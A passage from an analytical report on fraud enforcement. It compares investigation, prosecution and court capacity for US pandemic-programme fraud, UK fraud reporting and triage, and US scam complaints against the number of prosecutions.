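But staff numbers only partly explain the number of convictions. Between 2019 and 2021, staff grew by 17 per cent while convictions almost quadrupled, because investigators suddenly had plenty of obvious fraud to choose from and help from other agencies. Convictions also come a year or more after investigations, so those in 2024 partly reflect the rush of cases opened in 2022.

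That delay also explains why the office opened far fewer cases after 2022 even as it hired, since its agents were busy with existing ones. The current inspector general told the Senate in February that the office had about 500 active investigations (Kirk, 2026). At roughly 200 new cases a year, that implies each case takes about two and a half years. The office expected 173 staff in 2026 but requested funding for only 154 in 2027.

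### Charges and recoveries

By the end of 2024, the Justice Department had publicly announced charges against at least 3,096 defendants for fraud against pandemic programmes, according to GAO's April report. Of these, 2,532 had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Among the defendants who had been sentenced, 81 per cent received prison terms, most often of one to five years.

Only 117 of the 2,532 convictions came from trials, spread over almost five years and the whole country, so a shortage of trial time can hardly explain the low total. There was fewer than one conviction for every 1,500 of Ware's 4 million suspect loans, even counting convictions for unemployment fraud. The bottleneck came earlier, among the people who investigate cases and prepare charges.

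The same is true of unemployment fraud. The House Ways and Means Committee (2025) counted 600 criminal cases involving losses of just over $300 million, which is at most 0.3 per cent of GAO's estimate. Prosecutors had another 1,648 matters open without charges, and the Labor Department had received 157,000 complaints.

The committee also said that the government had recovered $5 billion of the unemployment money, or "less than 4%". That percentage is correct for GAO's upper estimate of $135 billion, but the share recovered is 5 per cent if GAO's lower estimate is used.

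Much more of the loan money came back, but mostly outside the courts. Ware reported that by late 2023 financial institutions had returned over $8 billion of disaster-loan money to the SBA, and borrowers another $20 billion. By the end of that year, forfeitures had brought in more than $1 billion, and courts had ordered about $882 million in restitution across all pandemic criminal cases, though offenders may not have paid all of it. Financial institutions alone had thus returned about nine times as much as criminal courts had ordered offenders to repay. Some of the $20 billion must have come from honest borrowers who no longer needed their loans, so the $28 billion total is not all recovered fraud.

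The SBA also classed improper Paycheck Protection loans of $25,000 or less as "immaterial" and usually didn't try to recover them, according to WMAL's *Feds Left Billions in Pandemic Loans in Hands of Potential Fraudsters*. The inspector general objected. A threshold like this saves staff time, but someone with a list of stolen identities can stay below it by taking out a $20,000 loan under each name.

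In September 2026 the government tried a penalty that needs very little investigation. According to CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs* (2026), Vice President JD Vance announced that about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding the loan programmes could no longer get federal loans. He also announced criminal charges against 80 people, according to WHNZ's *Vance Announces COVID Fraud Charges In Kansas City* (2026). A ban can reach thousands of times as many people as a prosecution because the government doesn't have to prove each case to a jury first. For the same reason, it will also penalise some people who did nothing wrong. It is badly suited to identity fraud because the name on a fraudulent loan may be the victim's, and the thief can apply again under a different name.

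### Ten years to prosecute

Prosecutors normally have five years to charge a federal fraud. In August 2022 Congress extended this to ten years for fraud against both SBA loan programmes, so prosecutors can charge a fraud committed in April 2020 until April 2030, and the last ones until 2032. According to *Oklahoma prosecutors are still charging pandemic fraud* (Howell, 2026), federal prosecutors in the Western District of Oklahoma had won 36 convictions in 37 pandemic fraud cases by November 2026 and planned to keep charging people until the time limit expired.

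Unemployment fraud kept the five-year statute of limitations. The earliest cases began to expire on 27 March 2025, according to the Office of Congressman Yakym's *Congressman Yakym Votes to Prosecute Pandemic Fraudsters*. The House had passed a bill to double the limit 16 days earlier, but Congress Docket's page on the bill, *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud Enforcement Act*, showed no Senate vote by June 2026.

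Supporters of the bill pointed to the billions still missing and the open cases that would lapse without it. GAO also favoured longer limits. The argument against them is fairness. Even Kirk, who wants a ten-year limit for two more SBA grant programmes, acknowledged that time limits keep prosecutions reasonably close to the alleged offence. Someone accused in 2030 of lying on a form in 2020 may no longer have the payslips or witnesses to show that the form was true.

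The Senate's delay probably means the bill would come too late for most criminal cases, because Congress cannot revive a criminal case once its time limit has expired. The emergency unemployment programmes ended in September 2021, so the five-year limit has now passed for nearly all fraud against them. Prosecutors can still use the longer limits that apply to some frauds involving banks, and the bill would also extend the time for civil claims.

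A longer statute of limitations helps most when evidence arrives late. Whistleblowers may wait years before coming forward, and investigators may notice that two applications share a bank account only after combining data from several programmes. The extra time also lets an overloaded office finish difficult cases instead of choosing those it can charge before a deadline.

The longer time limit does not speed up investigations. The SBA's inspector general opened 1,878 cases between 2020 and 2025. At the 2025 rate, it would open about 1,230 more by the end of fiscal year 2032, for a total of roughly 3,100. If each case covered three leads, the office would have dealt with about 9 per cent of its 104,000 leads before the limit expired. Other agencies will deal with some of the rest, but most leads will probably still lapse, just at a later date. Congress could have prevented more of these lapses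 by funding investigators than by extending the limit. Cases also get harder to prove as they age, and the SBA had to make lenders keep their loan records for ten years so that the evidence would still be available.

### Weak checks or weak enforcement

The government's decision to pay first and check afterwards explains the losses better than a shortage of investigators does. GAO found that the SBA did not have its full screening process in place until it had paid out about 55 per cent of the disaster-loan money and approved about 66 per cent of the Paycheck Protection money. According to the SBA, most of the fraud took place in the first nine months.

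No plausible number of detectives could have stopped the Paycheck Protection fraud. The Justice Department announced its first charges on 5 May 2020, about a month after the programme began, which is unusually fast for a fraud case. By then lenders had already approved hundreds of billions of dollars in loans. GAO found that many defendants had no apparent link to organised crime and seemed to have taken an unexpected opportunity. Proper checks would have denied some of them that opportunity.

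Weak enforcement explains why most of the people responsible will never face charges, which could encourage fraud against the next emergency programme. The pandemic figures can't show whether it encouraged fraud at the time, because the programmes closed before offenders could learn how low the risk of conviction was. The surge is therefore a weak test of the overload loop.

### What simple checks would have caught

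Investigators from several agencies identified $5.4 billion in loans obtained with more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers, such as ones that did not match the applicant's details. Checking the numbers before payment could have stopped most of these loans. But the $5.4 billion is less than 3 per cent of Ware's $200 billion fraud estimate, or 15 per cent of the SBA's $36 billion estimate.

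The check would miss thieves who had a real person's name, date of birth and matching Social Security number. Kirk described a former dentist in Oregon who used the stolen identities of more than 40 people to apply for over $170 million in aid, and received or caused the SBA to pay out more than $11.5 million. One of his victims, whose Social Security number was genuine, found herself listed in a federal database as the recipient of a $3.4 million grant for a fake catering business she had never heard of. Ware thought the SBA should have verified that businesses had existed before the pandemic, which would require tax records or something similar.

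SBA officials conceded that checking applicants against the Treasury's Do Not Pay list, which identifies people and firms that may be ineligible for federal money, would also have saved money, but they did not say how much. When the SBA later used the list, it paid some applicants despite an alert, without enough evidence to justify the decision. Alerts are useful only if someone has time to investigate them, so even a simple check can create another queue of cases to review.

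The SBA's restaurant grants come closest to showing how much the timing of a fraud check matters. The agency accepted 3,790 applications through a company that supplied restaurants' payment systems, without confirming the sales figures that determined the size of each grant. The company warned that the sales were unverified and that 1,056 applications showed strong signs of fraud. The warning came in time for the SBA to stop about $278.4 million, but another $278.6 million had already gone to 2,172 recipients, leaving the agency to review those grants and ask for the money back. Some of the recipients may have been entitled to the money, since missing sales records do not prove fraud.

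## England and Wales: from fraud report to Crown Court trial

The American pandemic cases show how particular agencies coped with far more fraud than they could investigate. Government statistics for England and Wales cover the whole process, with counts of frauds, police referrals, charges, court cases and sentences. The counts aren't fully comparable, but they show roughly where cases drop out.

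The widest count comes from the Crime Survey, in which people describe crimes against them, including ones they never reported. Its estimate was over 4 million frauds against individuals in the year to September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). That was 45 per cent of the crime the survey measured, and about one adult in 14 was a victim.

### Four million frauds, 5,530 charges

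Far fewer frauds enter the official records. In the year to March 2025, victims reported 299,046 to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, recorded another 381,709 and 545,023 respectively. The police figures in the table come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025). The survey estimate and the number of people sentenced come from the strategy.

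| Stage | Number | Year to |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds against individuals (survey estimate) | over 4 million | September 2025 |
| Frauds on record with all three bodies | 1,225,778 | March 2025 |
| Frauds on record with Action Fraud alone | 299,046 | March 2025 |
| Frauds sent to police forces to investigate | 50,715 | March 2025 |
| Frauds that forces closed, with any result | 42,847 | March 2025 |
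| Frauds that forces closed with a charge or summons | 5,530 | March 2025 |
| People sentenced for fraud | 3,631 | September 2025 |

The charge rate is charges divided by offences, so it depends heavily on which offences go into the division.

| Offences counted | Charge rate | One charge for every |
|---|---|---|
| Action Fraud reports | 1.8% | 54 frauds |
| All recorded frauds | 0.45% | 222 frauds |
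| Survey estimate | less than 0.14% | 720 frauds or more |

The first rate is closest to a victim's chance that reporting a fraud will lead to a charge. It is somewhat too high, because the 5,530 charges include some frauds that only the industry bodies recorded. The survey rate is closer to an offender's risk of being charged for a given fraud, because it includes frauds that nobody reported. It leaves out frauds against businesses, which a separate government survey estimated at 6.04 million a year for British firms. Adding those would lower the rate to about one charge for every 1,800 frauds.

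These are risks per fraud, and most professional offenders commit more than one. If every fraud carried an independent 0.14 per cent chance of a charge, someone who committed 200 of them would have about a one-in-four chance of facing at least one charge. In practice the chances are not independent, because they depend on the offender. A careful offender abroad may face almost no risk on any of his 200 frauds, while a careless one in Leeds faces a high risk on each.

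For comparison, 6.3 per cent of the thefts, assaults and other offences against victims that police recorded that year had led to a charge by the end of the year. The same rate can't be calculated for fraud because nobody can link the charges to particular frauds. The 5,530 charges are those that forces recorded during the year, whenever the fraud took place. Fraud cases take well over a year and a half to reach a charge, so most of these probably began with reports from 2022 or 2023.

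Comparing charges with referrals from the same year can be misleading. Charges rose by 49 per cent in a year, from 3,699 to 5,530, but fell from 15 per cent to 11 per cent of referrals, because referrals doubled and most of the new cases were still far from a charging decision.

### Choosing one report in twenty-five

Action Fraud took reports but did not investigate them. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, a unit of the City of London Police, read the reports and decided which to send to local forces. It screened out reports that lacked a viable line of enquiry, such as a suspect's name or a bank account in Britain. If several reports seemed to involve the same offender, it bundled them. A bundle could hold anything from one offence to hundreds.

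Central triage makes sense for fraud because a gang's victims live all over the country, and a local detective would see only a few of the reports that mention its bank account. The bureau sent police forces the equivalent of about 4 per cent of all recorded frauds.

Referrals to police forces rose from 24,870 to 50,715 in a year. The Home Office attributes the rise to a better way of identifying cases that police could pursue, and to one very large case sent to London's Metropolitan Police, whose referrals rose from 4,834 to 27,832. Referrals to all other forces combined rose by about 14 per cent.

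The better selection does seem to have helped, judging by how forces closed their cases.

| How forces closed fraud offences | Year to March 2024 | Year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or summons | 3,699 | 5,530 |
| Known suspect and willing victim, but problems with the evidence | 9,914 | 13,026 |
| Problems with the evidence, and victim did not support action | 7,392 | 7,504 |
| No suspect found | 16,296 | 12,552 |
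| Other results | 4,311 | 4,235 |
| Total | 41,612 | 42,847 |

Police forces closed only 3 per cent more offences than the year before, but they brought charges in 1,831 more and closed 3,744 fewer because no suspect had been identified. If that pattern lasts, triage can raise the number of charges without much extra capacity by keeping detectives off cases they have no realistic chance of solving.

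These figures cover only one year, though, and the table counts offences, so a single defendant with hundreds of victims could account for much of the rise in charges. The total for closed frauds is also unreliable. The City of London force's count rose from 375 to 2,610, an increase larger than the national one, while a data problem left the Metropolitan Police figure too low. Five forces attributed their higher totals to better record-keeping. Four others, including Kent and the West Midlands, said they had closed more offences because the bureau had sent them more, which suggests that some forces had spare capacity.

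The table also helps show whether police have too many frauds to investigate or frauds that nobody could solve. Forces had a suspect in at least 56 per cent of the offences they closed. For every offence they charged, they closed more than two others in which they had a suspect and a victim who wanted action, but not enough evidence. Some of those cases may have been too weak to charge however long a detective worked on them, while in others another month spent obtaining bank records might have produced enough evidence. Both kinds are recorded as "evidential difficulties", so the table cannot separate them. The bureau had already removed most of the cases with anonymous suspects, so the 56 per cent is a poor guide to the frauds it never sent to forces.

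Prioritising cases by the size of the loss would not solve the problem either. The Home Office estimates that about 75,000 frauds in the year to March 2024 cost the victim £10,000 or more. That is more than the bureau referred the following year, and almost 14 times the number of charges. Even if every charge had been for a fraud of this size, more than nine in ten of these frauds would have ended without a charge.

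### Report Fraud and the 37-day wait

Action Fraud dated from 2013, and the government says it could not manage the number of frauds people now report. A new service, Report Fraud, replaced it on 4 December 2025. An automated system puts callers in the right queue, and software identifies the crime each report describes. The service also looks for details that a bank could act on almost immediately, such as the account that received the money.

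City of London Police, who run the service, say that between January and June 2026 the average time to assess a report, decide whether to send it to a force and update the victim fell from 37 days to five.

In the year to March 2025, Action Fraud recorded about 355,000 frauds and computer crimes, or roughly 970 a day. By Little's law, about 36,000 reports are waiting at any time if each takes 37 days, and about 4,900 if each takes five. Cutting the queue by about 31,000 reports shows that better software and organisation can speed up intake considerably.

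Police are not necessarily investigating more of the reports. More than 180,000 victims received an outcome over those six months, but an outcome can be an explanation of why the police closed the case. In the last two full years of Action Fraud, the bureau's referrals were equivalent to about 8 per cent and then 17 per cent of the frauds victims reported. If those proportions still hold, between 150,000 and 166,000 of the 180,000 victims learned that nobody would investigate.

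A victim who learns within a week that their case won't be investigated can stop waiting for a detective and concentrate on getting a refund from the bank. Faster decisions also help the cases that go forward, because suspects have had less time to close accounts and throw away phones. But five days is still too slow to catch most stolen money before it moves on, so the direct alerts to banks may matter more than speeding up decisions.

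The statistics that would settle the question have not been published. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) came out in July without its usual chapter on fraud, because the department had let City of London Police suspend the figures while they reconciled records from the old and new systems. The department has promised to publish the chapter later. The chapter's figures for referrals and charges will be a better test of Report Fraud than the five-day average. A rise in referrals alone would not be enough to show improvement, since forces closed barely more offences in the year when referrals doubled.

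### 626 days to a charge

A fraud case takes more than 626 days on average to reach a charge, compared with 80 days for the average criminal case. If the 626 days run from the victim's first report, cutting 32 days from intake shortens the wait for a charge by about 5 per cent.

Gathering and reviewing evidence takes up much of the remaining time. Over two-thirds of frauds have an international element, so detectives depend on foreign banks and police forces. Investigators must also search a suspect's seized devices for anything that might help the defence, as part of a duty called disclosure. The main disclosure rules date from 1996, when a fraud file might have filled a few cabinets. One phone can now hold hundreds of thousands of messages, and a gang may have dozens of phones.

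If the prosecution overlooks a message that supports the defendant's account, the trial may collapse or an innocent person may go to prison, so investigators can't just read a sample.

Fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56 per cent since 2015, according to the Home Office. About 82 per cent of prosecutions over the past five years have ended in a conviction, and that rate has barely changed. So the problem is that fewer cases reach court, not that courts have become noticeably harder to convince in that time. Prosecutors might be turning down weaker cases to protect their success rate, but police close many files for lack of evidence, which suggests that many cases never reach a prosecutor.

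In Becker's terms, the probability of punishment has dropped sharply. Even if there were no more frauds now than in 2015, each would be less than half as likely to lead to a prosecution. Offenders may not have noticed the drop. According to the strategy, organised criminals see fraud as low in risk and high in reward, but they could have thought the same in 2015.

AI cannot have started this decline, which was well under way before chatbots could write scams. AI's effect on prosecutions would also be hard to see yet because of the delay. At the average pace, a fraud reported in early 2026 would reach a charge in late 2027 and a trial some time after that.

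### A full court, mostly with other cases

The Crown Court hears the more serious criminal cases, and its trials usually have a judge and jury. Magistrates deal with the rest. The Crown Court had 78,329 open cases in June 2025 and 80,203 by December, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025, 2026). In *Court reform and the future of jury trials* (2026), Lord Anderson, a member of the House of Lords committee on justice, says the total is twice its pre-pandemic level.

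In the first three months of 2026, the backlog fell slightly, to about 80,000. In *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), the Criminal Bar Association welcomed the first quarterly fall since 2023 and said it cast doubt on the government's case for restricting jury trials. But the next figures put the backlog at a record of nearly 81,000, with almost a third of cases open for a year or longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). New figures are due on 10 December 2026.

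The court completed 27,837 cases between April and June, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost nine months, even if no new cases arrived.

As a rough upper limit, fraud makes up just under 4 per cent of the cases the Crown Court completes. If 3,631 people were sentenced for fraud in a year and 82 per cent of prosecutions succeed, prosecutors took about 4,400 people to court. The upper limit compares that number with the 114,490 cases the Crown Court completed in 2025, and assumes each person had a separate case there. The true share must be lower, because magistrates handle some frauds and many defendants share a case.

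Fraud's share of the backlog could still be larger than its share of new cases. If fraud made up 3 per cent of new cases and each took three times as long to complete as the average non-fraud case, then by Little's law fraud would make up about 8 per cent of the backlog. Fraud could also take up a disproportionate share of courtroom time, since a single fraud trial can last for months.

Fraud cases add to the congestion in the courts, but mainly they are delayed by congestion that other cases cause. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026), the number of open cases in the magistrates' courts, covering every kind of crime, grew by 70 per cent from 223,577 at the end of 2019 to 380,230 in June 2026. Police have also been charging more people with offences other than fraud. The Home Office reports that charges for theft, violence and other offences against victims rose by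 about 44,000 in the year to March 2026, which is eight times the total number of fraud charges in the year to March 2025.

AI hardly appears in these numbers. Victims mentioned it in only 956 reports in 2025–26, and few of those can have reached a courtroom. Nor was there a surge in reporting in the last full year of figures, when reports to Action Fraud fell by 4 per cent and total recorded fraud rose by 1 per cent. The number of frauds may still have grown, with victims reporting a smaller share of them. But if AI does produce many more cases, triage will keep most of them out of the courts, as it does now.

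The courts matter more if the police get better at solving fraud. Returning to the 2015 level of prosecutions would mean taking roughly 10,000 people to court each year instead of 4,400. If each of the extra 5,600 had a separate case in the Crown Court, and the court had no spare time to hear them, fraud alone would increase the backlog by about 7 per cent a year. Many of these defendants would plead guilty, which takes far less time than a trial. Even so, if the government hired thousands of fraud detectives and left the courts as they are, some of the extra cases would remain untried.

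### Judges without juries

Ministers want to save court time by letting a judge alone try the longest and most technical fraud cases. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, recommended this in his review of the criminal courts for the government, and it became part of the Courts and Tribunals Bill in February 2026. The Bill would also have removed juries from many other trials, but on 4 October, after strong opposition, the government dropped that plan and kept the part on fraud.

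The relevant part is clause 4, which a committee of MPs debated in April. As it then stood, the clause would let a judge order a trial without a jury after considering how technical and how long the case would be. At least one of the charges would have to come from a list of financial crimes that includes conspiracy to defraud, false accounting, insider dealing, money laundering and bribery. Cases involving the most serious homicide charges or sexual offences would still be tried by jury.

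In the debate transcribed in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 4* (2026), Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, said she had in mind cases such as a conspiracy that runs through dozens of linked companies in several countries, with thousands of pages of bank records and encrypted messages and a trial that lasts for months. Opponents objected that one listed charge could take away a defendant's jury for everything else on the indictment, including a serious assault. They proposed requiring every charge to be on the list, and lost by nine votes to six. Sackman replied that fraud cases usually include related charges, such as handling stolen goods, that aren't on the list.

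Yasmin Qureshi, a Labour MP who used to prosecute complex cases, said she had never seen a jury that could not follow the evidence. She saw no reason for a trial without a jury to be shorter, because the prosecutor has to take the judge through the same documents and prove the same links. She argued that a jury makes things simpler in one respect, because it can leave the room while the lawyers dispute whether it should see a piece of evidence. A judge sitting alone has to hear the evidence to rule on it, and then disregard it if it is inadmissible.

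Another MP cited Geoffrey Rivlin, a retired judge, who thinks juries keep long trials moving because everyone has a reason not to keep twelve people waiting. He also pointed out that the main question in many fraud trials is whether the defendant was dishonest, which is not a technical matter.

Much of this is professional experience, and barristers can't see what happens in the jury room. But the burden of proof is on those who want the change, and they have offered little evidence. Andrew Herd and Ed Vickers, barristers who examined the Bill in March, said the government had no evidence for its claim that the change could shorten trials (Herd and Vickers, 2026, *Complex Fraud Trials without Juries?*). The Bar Council, which represents barristers, said the Bill's changes to jury trials would use up resources without reducing the backlog.

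The government's argument has also shifted. In March, the Home Office said in the fraud strategy that judge-only trials would bring faster results. In October, the Ministry of Justice stressed the personal and financial burden on jurors of sitting through a trial for months. This is a stronger argument, because it holds even if judge-only trials are no faster. It would be easier to weigh against the loss of a jury if ministers presented it as the main reason for the change.

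Any effect on the backlog would be small. Suppose there were 50 such trials a year, each lasting 80 court days, and a judge sitting alone could finish them in a fifth less time. That would free 800 court days, enough for 160 ordinary five-day trials, or about 0.2 per cent of the backlog. A judge would also need time to write reasons for a conviction, which a jury does not have to give.

Removing juries would also do little to shorten the wait before trial, because most of the 626 days pass before a jury is chosen. In *Will removing juries speed up fraud trials?* (2026), the lawyer Chloe-Jane Belton rightly asks whether the change would meaningfully reduce delay, rather than whether judges understand accounts better than jurors.

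The Bill is not yet law. The Commons passed it on 13 October and the Lords debated it at report stage on 1 December, according to the UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). If the Lords amend the Bill, it will go back to the Commons.

### Letting software read the evidence

The fraud strategy promises over £250 million between 2026 and 2029. It aims to modernise the disclosure rules and use AI to review digital evidence, which the Home Office expects to free up millions of police hours. This plan targets the slowest stage between report and trial more directly than the strategy's other plans for the criminal courts.

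Software that reviews digital material could shorten fraud cases considerably, but they would still be slow. If this review takes up a third of the 626 days and software halves that time, the average case would reach a charge in about 520 days, still more than six times as long as the average crime takes. The software would not shorten the wait for foreign banks to respond.

The harder problem is that the software can miss evidence that would help the defence. In a case with a million messages, 200 of which would help the defence, a tool that finds 98 per cent of those 200 would still miss four, and one of the four could show that the defendant believed the investment was real. Tired officers miss messages too, and may well miss more. A fair test would give officers and the software the same files and compare what each misses. Without such tests, defence lawyers have good reason to challenge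 how the police set up the software, and those challenges would take up more court time.

Offenders' use of AI may also reduce the savings. A gang can use AI to hold thousands of long conversations at almost no cost, and somebody has to review all the records left on its servers before a trial.

### Civil penalties

The strategy also includes alternatives to the criminal courts. It says civil action will often work better against high-volume fraud when there is too little evidence to prosecute. The Home Office is supporting police pilots, due by 2028, that use civil law to recover money for victims. It is also considering civil penalties for fraud and for helping to launder money. A new power to impose such penalties for fraud against public bodies could serve as a model.

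Police closed 13,026 frauds in which they had a suspect and a willing victim but problems with the evidence. Some of these might succeed as civil cases, which have a lower standard of proof. If a fifth did, they would produce about 2,600 penalties, compared with 5,530 charges. But civil penalties would not address the 12,552 frauds with no suspect, or most of those the bureau never referred.

The Home Office cites the case of an online retailer as evidence that civil action can work. The retailer won 590 claims against customers who had cheated it over returned goods, and defendants had paid £271,000 to settle 438 of them, or about £620 each. No detective would take on losses that small. The example is a favourable one, however, because the retailer had taken an order from each of these people and presumably knew where to find them. A victim has no such record of a caller who poses as a bank's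 security team. American regulators' experience with robocalls shows that a large penalty achieves little against someone they can't find or who has no money.

Civil penalties could fall mainly on the people who are easiest to find. In many frauds that means the owner of the bank account that received the money, who is often young or poor and may have lent the account to someone else for a small fee. The strategy describes a 15-year-old boy in care, called Ace, whom criminals groomed online and threatened until he laundered money for them. A prosecutor can decide that a charge would be wrong in a case like his. A system issuing thousands of penalties quickly would need somebody to make the same judgement each time, which would take the staff time that civil penalties are meant to save.

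### The Online Crime Centre

The largest change of approach is the Online Crime Centre, which has £31 million of government money and is intended to start in April 2026. Police, intelligence agencies, banks, telephone companies and technology firms are to share what they know about the phone numbers, websites and accounts that fraudsters use, so that the companies can block calls, freeze accounts and take down sites. The Home Office says that enforcement against offenders alone will not prevent widespread harm.

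That conclusion is sensible, given how few frauds lead to a charge. A bank can freeze an account without proving who controls it, and blocking accounts and numbers makes each attempt harder, even for a gang abroad that British police could never arrest. Blocking also doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the messages.

Spammers recovered within months of losing McColo, though, and fraudsters will also replace what they lose here. The centre will have to block what gangs use faster than they can buy replacements, and it lacks some of the tools. American carriers already run a national scheme for tracing suspicious calls, but Britain does not plan to have one until early 2028. The companies will also make mistakes, and an honest shop that loses its bank account for a week, without the prior hearing a defendant would get, may be unable to pay its staff.

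The Crime Survey is a better guide to whether the centre works than counts of blocked phone numbers and closed websites. It includes frauds that victims never report, and it does not depend on how busy the police are. The counts will not show whether the centre works, because they will also rise if a gang registers ten sites for every one it used to need.

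## United States: a million complaints and few prosecutions

England and Wales publish enough figures to show roughly where fraud cases drop out, but the United States, despite its larger complaint totals, has no official series connecting complaints to charges. The FBI's national reporting site, the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Federal prosecutors charge a little over 4,000 people a year with white-collar crime of every kind, including tax evasion and health care fraud.

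### Where a complaint goes

Local police often tell fraud victims to file a complaint with the FBI's centre. Analysts there label the type of crime, check the stated loss and look for related complaints. They then send the information to an FBI field office, another agency or a police force, which may be local. A complaint can therefore go from the police to the FBI and back before anyone investigates it.

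The centre used to let victims choose the type of crime. Most chose the wrong one, which could send the complaint to the wrong investigators, so analysts now choose it instead. According to GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025), a review of how federal agencies deal with scams, there is no fixed threshold for investigating a complaint, and each field office sets its own priorities.

Grouping complaints can turn small losses into a federal case. In one example the FBI gave GAO, 50 complaints about fake computer repairs led to an investigation that found more than 14,000 victims. The scammers had charged $300 to $1,500 at a time. A specialist who has prosecuted scams told GAO that federal agencies generally don't take cases with losses below hundreds of thousands of dollars, so one victim's loss would normally have been too small for them to pursue.

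GAO staff also posed as victims. They bought gift cards and wired money, then sent seven complaints each to the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks, lenders and other financial companies. The FBI acknowledged the complaints through its website but didn't contact the staff afterwards. The FTC emailed advice. The consumer bureau forwarded three of its seven complaints to the companies involved. One gift card company froze the card and told the supposed victim to ask the FTC about a refund, but the FTC referred him back to the company.

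Only one of the five gift card complaints produced a refund, although every card still had money on it. The tests were too few to give a general success rate. Each gift card loss was $1,000 or less, and agencies with limited staff would reasonably put such cases aside. But a victim who doesn't know that may spend days waiting for a call while the scammer empties the card.

### Why the two national totals cannot be added

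The FTC received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC says those losses are a record, about 25 per cent higher than in 2024.

Adding the FBI's $20.9 billion to the FTC's total would give almost $37 billion, but it would count many losses twice. The FBI passes many of its complaints to the FTC's database, and some victims report to both agencies.

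The totals also cover different things. The FBI does not pass on complaints filed in a business's name. The complaints it received included about $3 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates an email account to divert a company's payment. The FBI also counts crimes other than fraud, such as data theft. By its classification, fraud made up 45 per cent of its complaints and 85 per cent of the losses.

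Most fraud victims complain to neither agency. The Justice Department estimated in 2015 that 15 per cent of fraud victims report to law enforcement, and a study the FTC cites found that about 5 per cent of people who experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes consumer complaints. After adjusting for unreported fraud, the FTC estimated losses for 2024 at $196 billion, compared with the $12.5 billion people reported, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*.

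That adjustment depends heavily on which victims don't report. The FTC's estimates for 2023 ranged from $23.7 billion to $158.3 billion, mainly because nobody knows whether people who lose large sums are as unlikely to report as those who lose a little. The $196 billion is better read as a possible total than as a measurement. Some people who do report overstate their losses to get attention sooner, FBI officials told GAO.

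Between 2023 and 2025, complaints to the FBI rose by about 15 per cent while reported losses rose by 67 per cent. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributed part of the increase in the FTC's own figures to a sharp rise in reports of losses of $100,000 or more. Agencies give such cases priority, so investigators' workload may have grown faster than the number of complaints. Few complaints mention AI, and those that do don't show how much of the increase in losses it caused.

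### Fewer prosecutions than in the 1990s

The best long series on federal prosecutions comes from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research group that obtains Justice Department case records under freedom of information law. TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025) is the source of the first three figures in the table. The last figure, from The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026), is a projection based on the first half of the year.

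| Fiscal year | White-collar prosecutions |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 10,909 |
| 2011 | 10,162 |
| 2024 | 4,332 |
| 2026 | a little over 4,000 |

The decline since 2011 has continued under presidents of both parties, though year-to-year changes are less consistent. Halfway through fiscal 2025, TRAC projected that the total would drop to 3,862, but by September its figures showed filings 12.4 per cent above the previous year. By June 2026, filings were 18 per cent below the previous year, according to TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026*.

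Most of these cases don't involve the scams people report to the FBI. Of the 428 prosecutions in June 2026, prosecutors classed about 18 (4.2 per cent) as consumer fraud. About 147 (34 per cent) were for fraud against health care and other federal programmes. Some scams against individuals are probably counted in other categories, such as identity theft or the large group labelled "other", so 18 is probably too low. Even so, federal prosecutors seem to spend far more time on fraud against public money than on fraud against individuals.

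Federal courts, however, sentenced people in 4,804 cases of theft, property destruction and fraud in fiscal 2025, up 13 per cent since 2021, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction & Fraud*. This rise may not reflect more fraud prosecutions, because 2021 was a pandemic year and the category includes ordinary theft. TRAC also estimates that cases take about three years to reach a sentence, so the 2025 figure mostly reflects charges from around 2022. Smith (2026) found in *Texas Feels the Fallout as Federal White-Collar Cases Decline* that the commission's figures for white-collar crime more broadly had fallen over three fiscal years.

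The cases that reach sentencing usually involve large losses. The median loss was $239,730, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Theft, Property Destruction, and Fraud*, and only 7 per cent of cases involved $6,500 or less. The average complaint to the FBI reported a loss of $20,699, about a twelfth of the median for sentenced cases.

The Justice Department (2026) called 2025 a record-setting year for its Fraud Section, but the section is one specialist unit, while TRAC counts cases across the country. The section charged 265 people, 194 of them with health care fraud, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*.

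### A shortage of staff, partly by choice

Nobody can calculate a charge rate for American scams from these figures. FBI officials told GAO that they don't record whether prosecutions resulting from complaints involve scams. State and local prosecutors also bring cases, and one defendant may account for thousands of complaints.

One study compared arrests for cybercrime in 2016 with the 298,728 complaints the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year. There were about three arrests for every 1,000 complaints. With an estimate of unreported crime included, there was about one arrest for every 2,000 offences. Both numbers are rough, because 63 per cent of eligible police agencies didn't send their arrest figures to the FBI, and the arrests included hackers as well as fraudsters.

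It is easier to show that prosecution is falling behind fraud than to measure how far behind it is. Losses reported to the FBI tripled from $6.9 billion in 2021 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while white-collar prosecutions are on course to be a sixth lower in 2026 than five years earlier. Prosecutions per dollar of reported loss are now little more than a quarter of what they were. Even if better reporting explained the entire increase in reported losses, prosecutors would still be bringing fewer cases than before.

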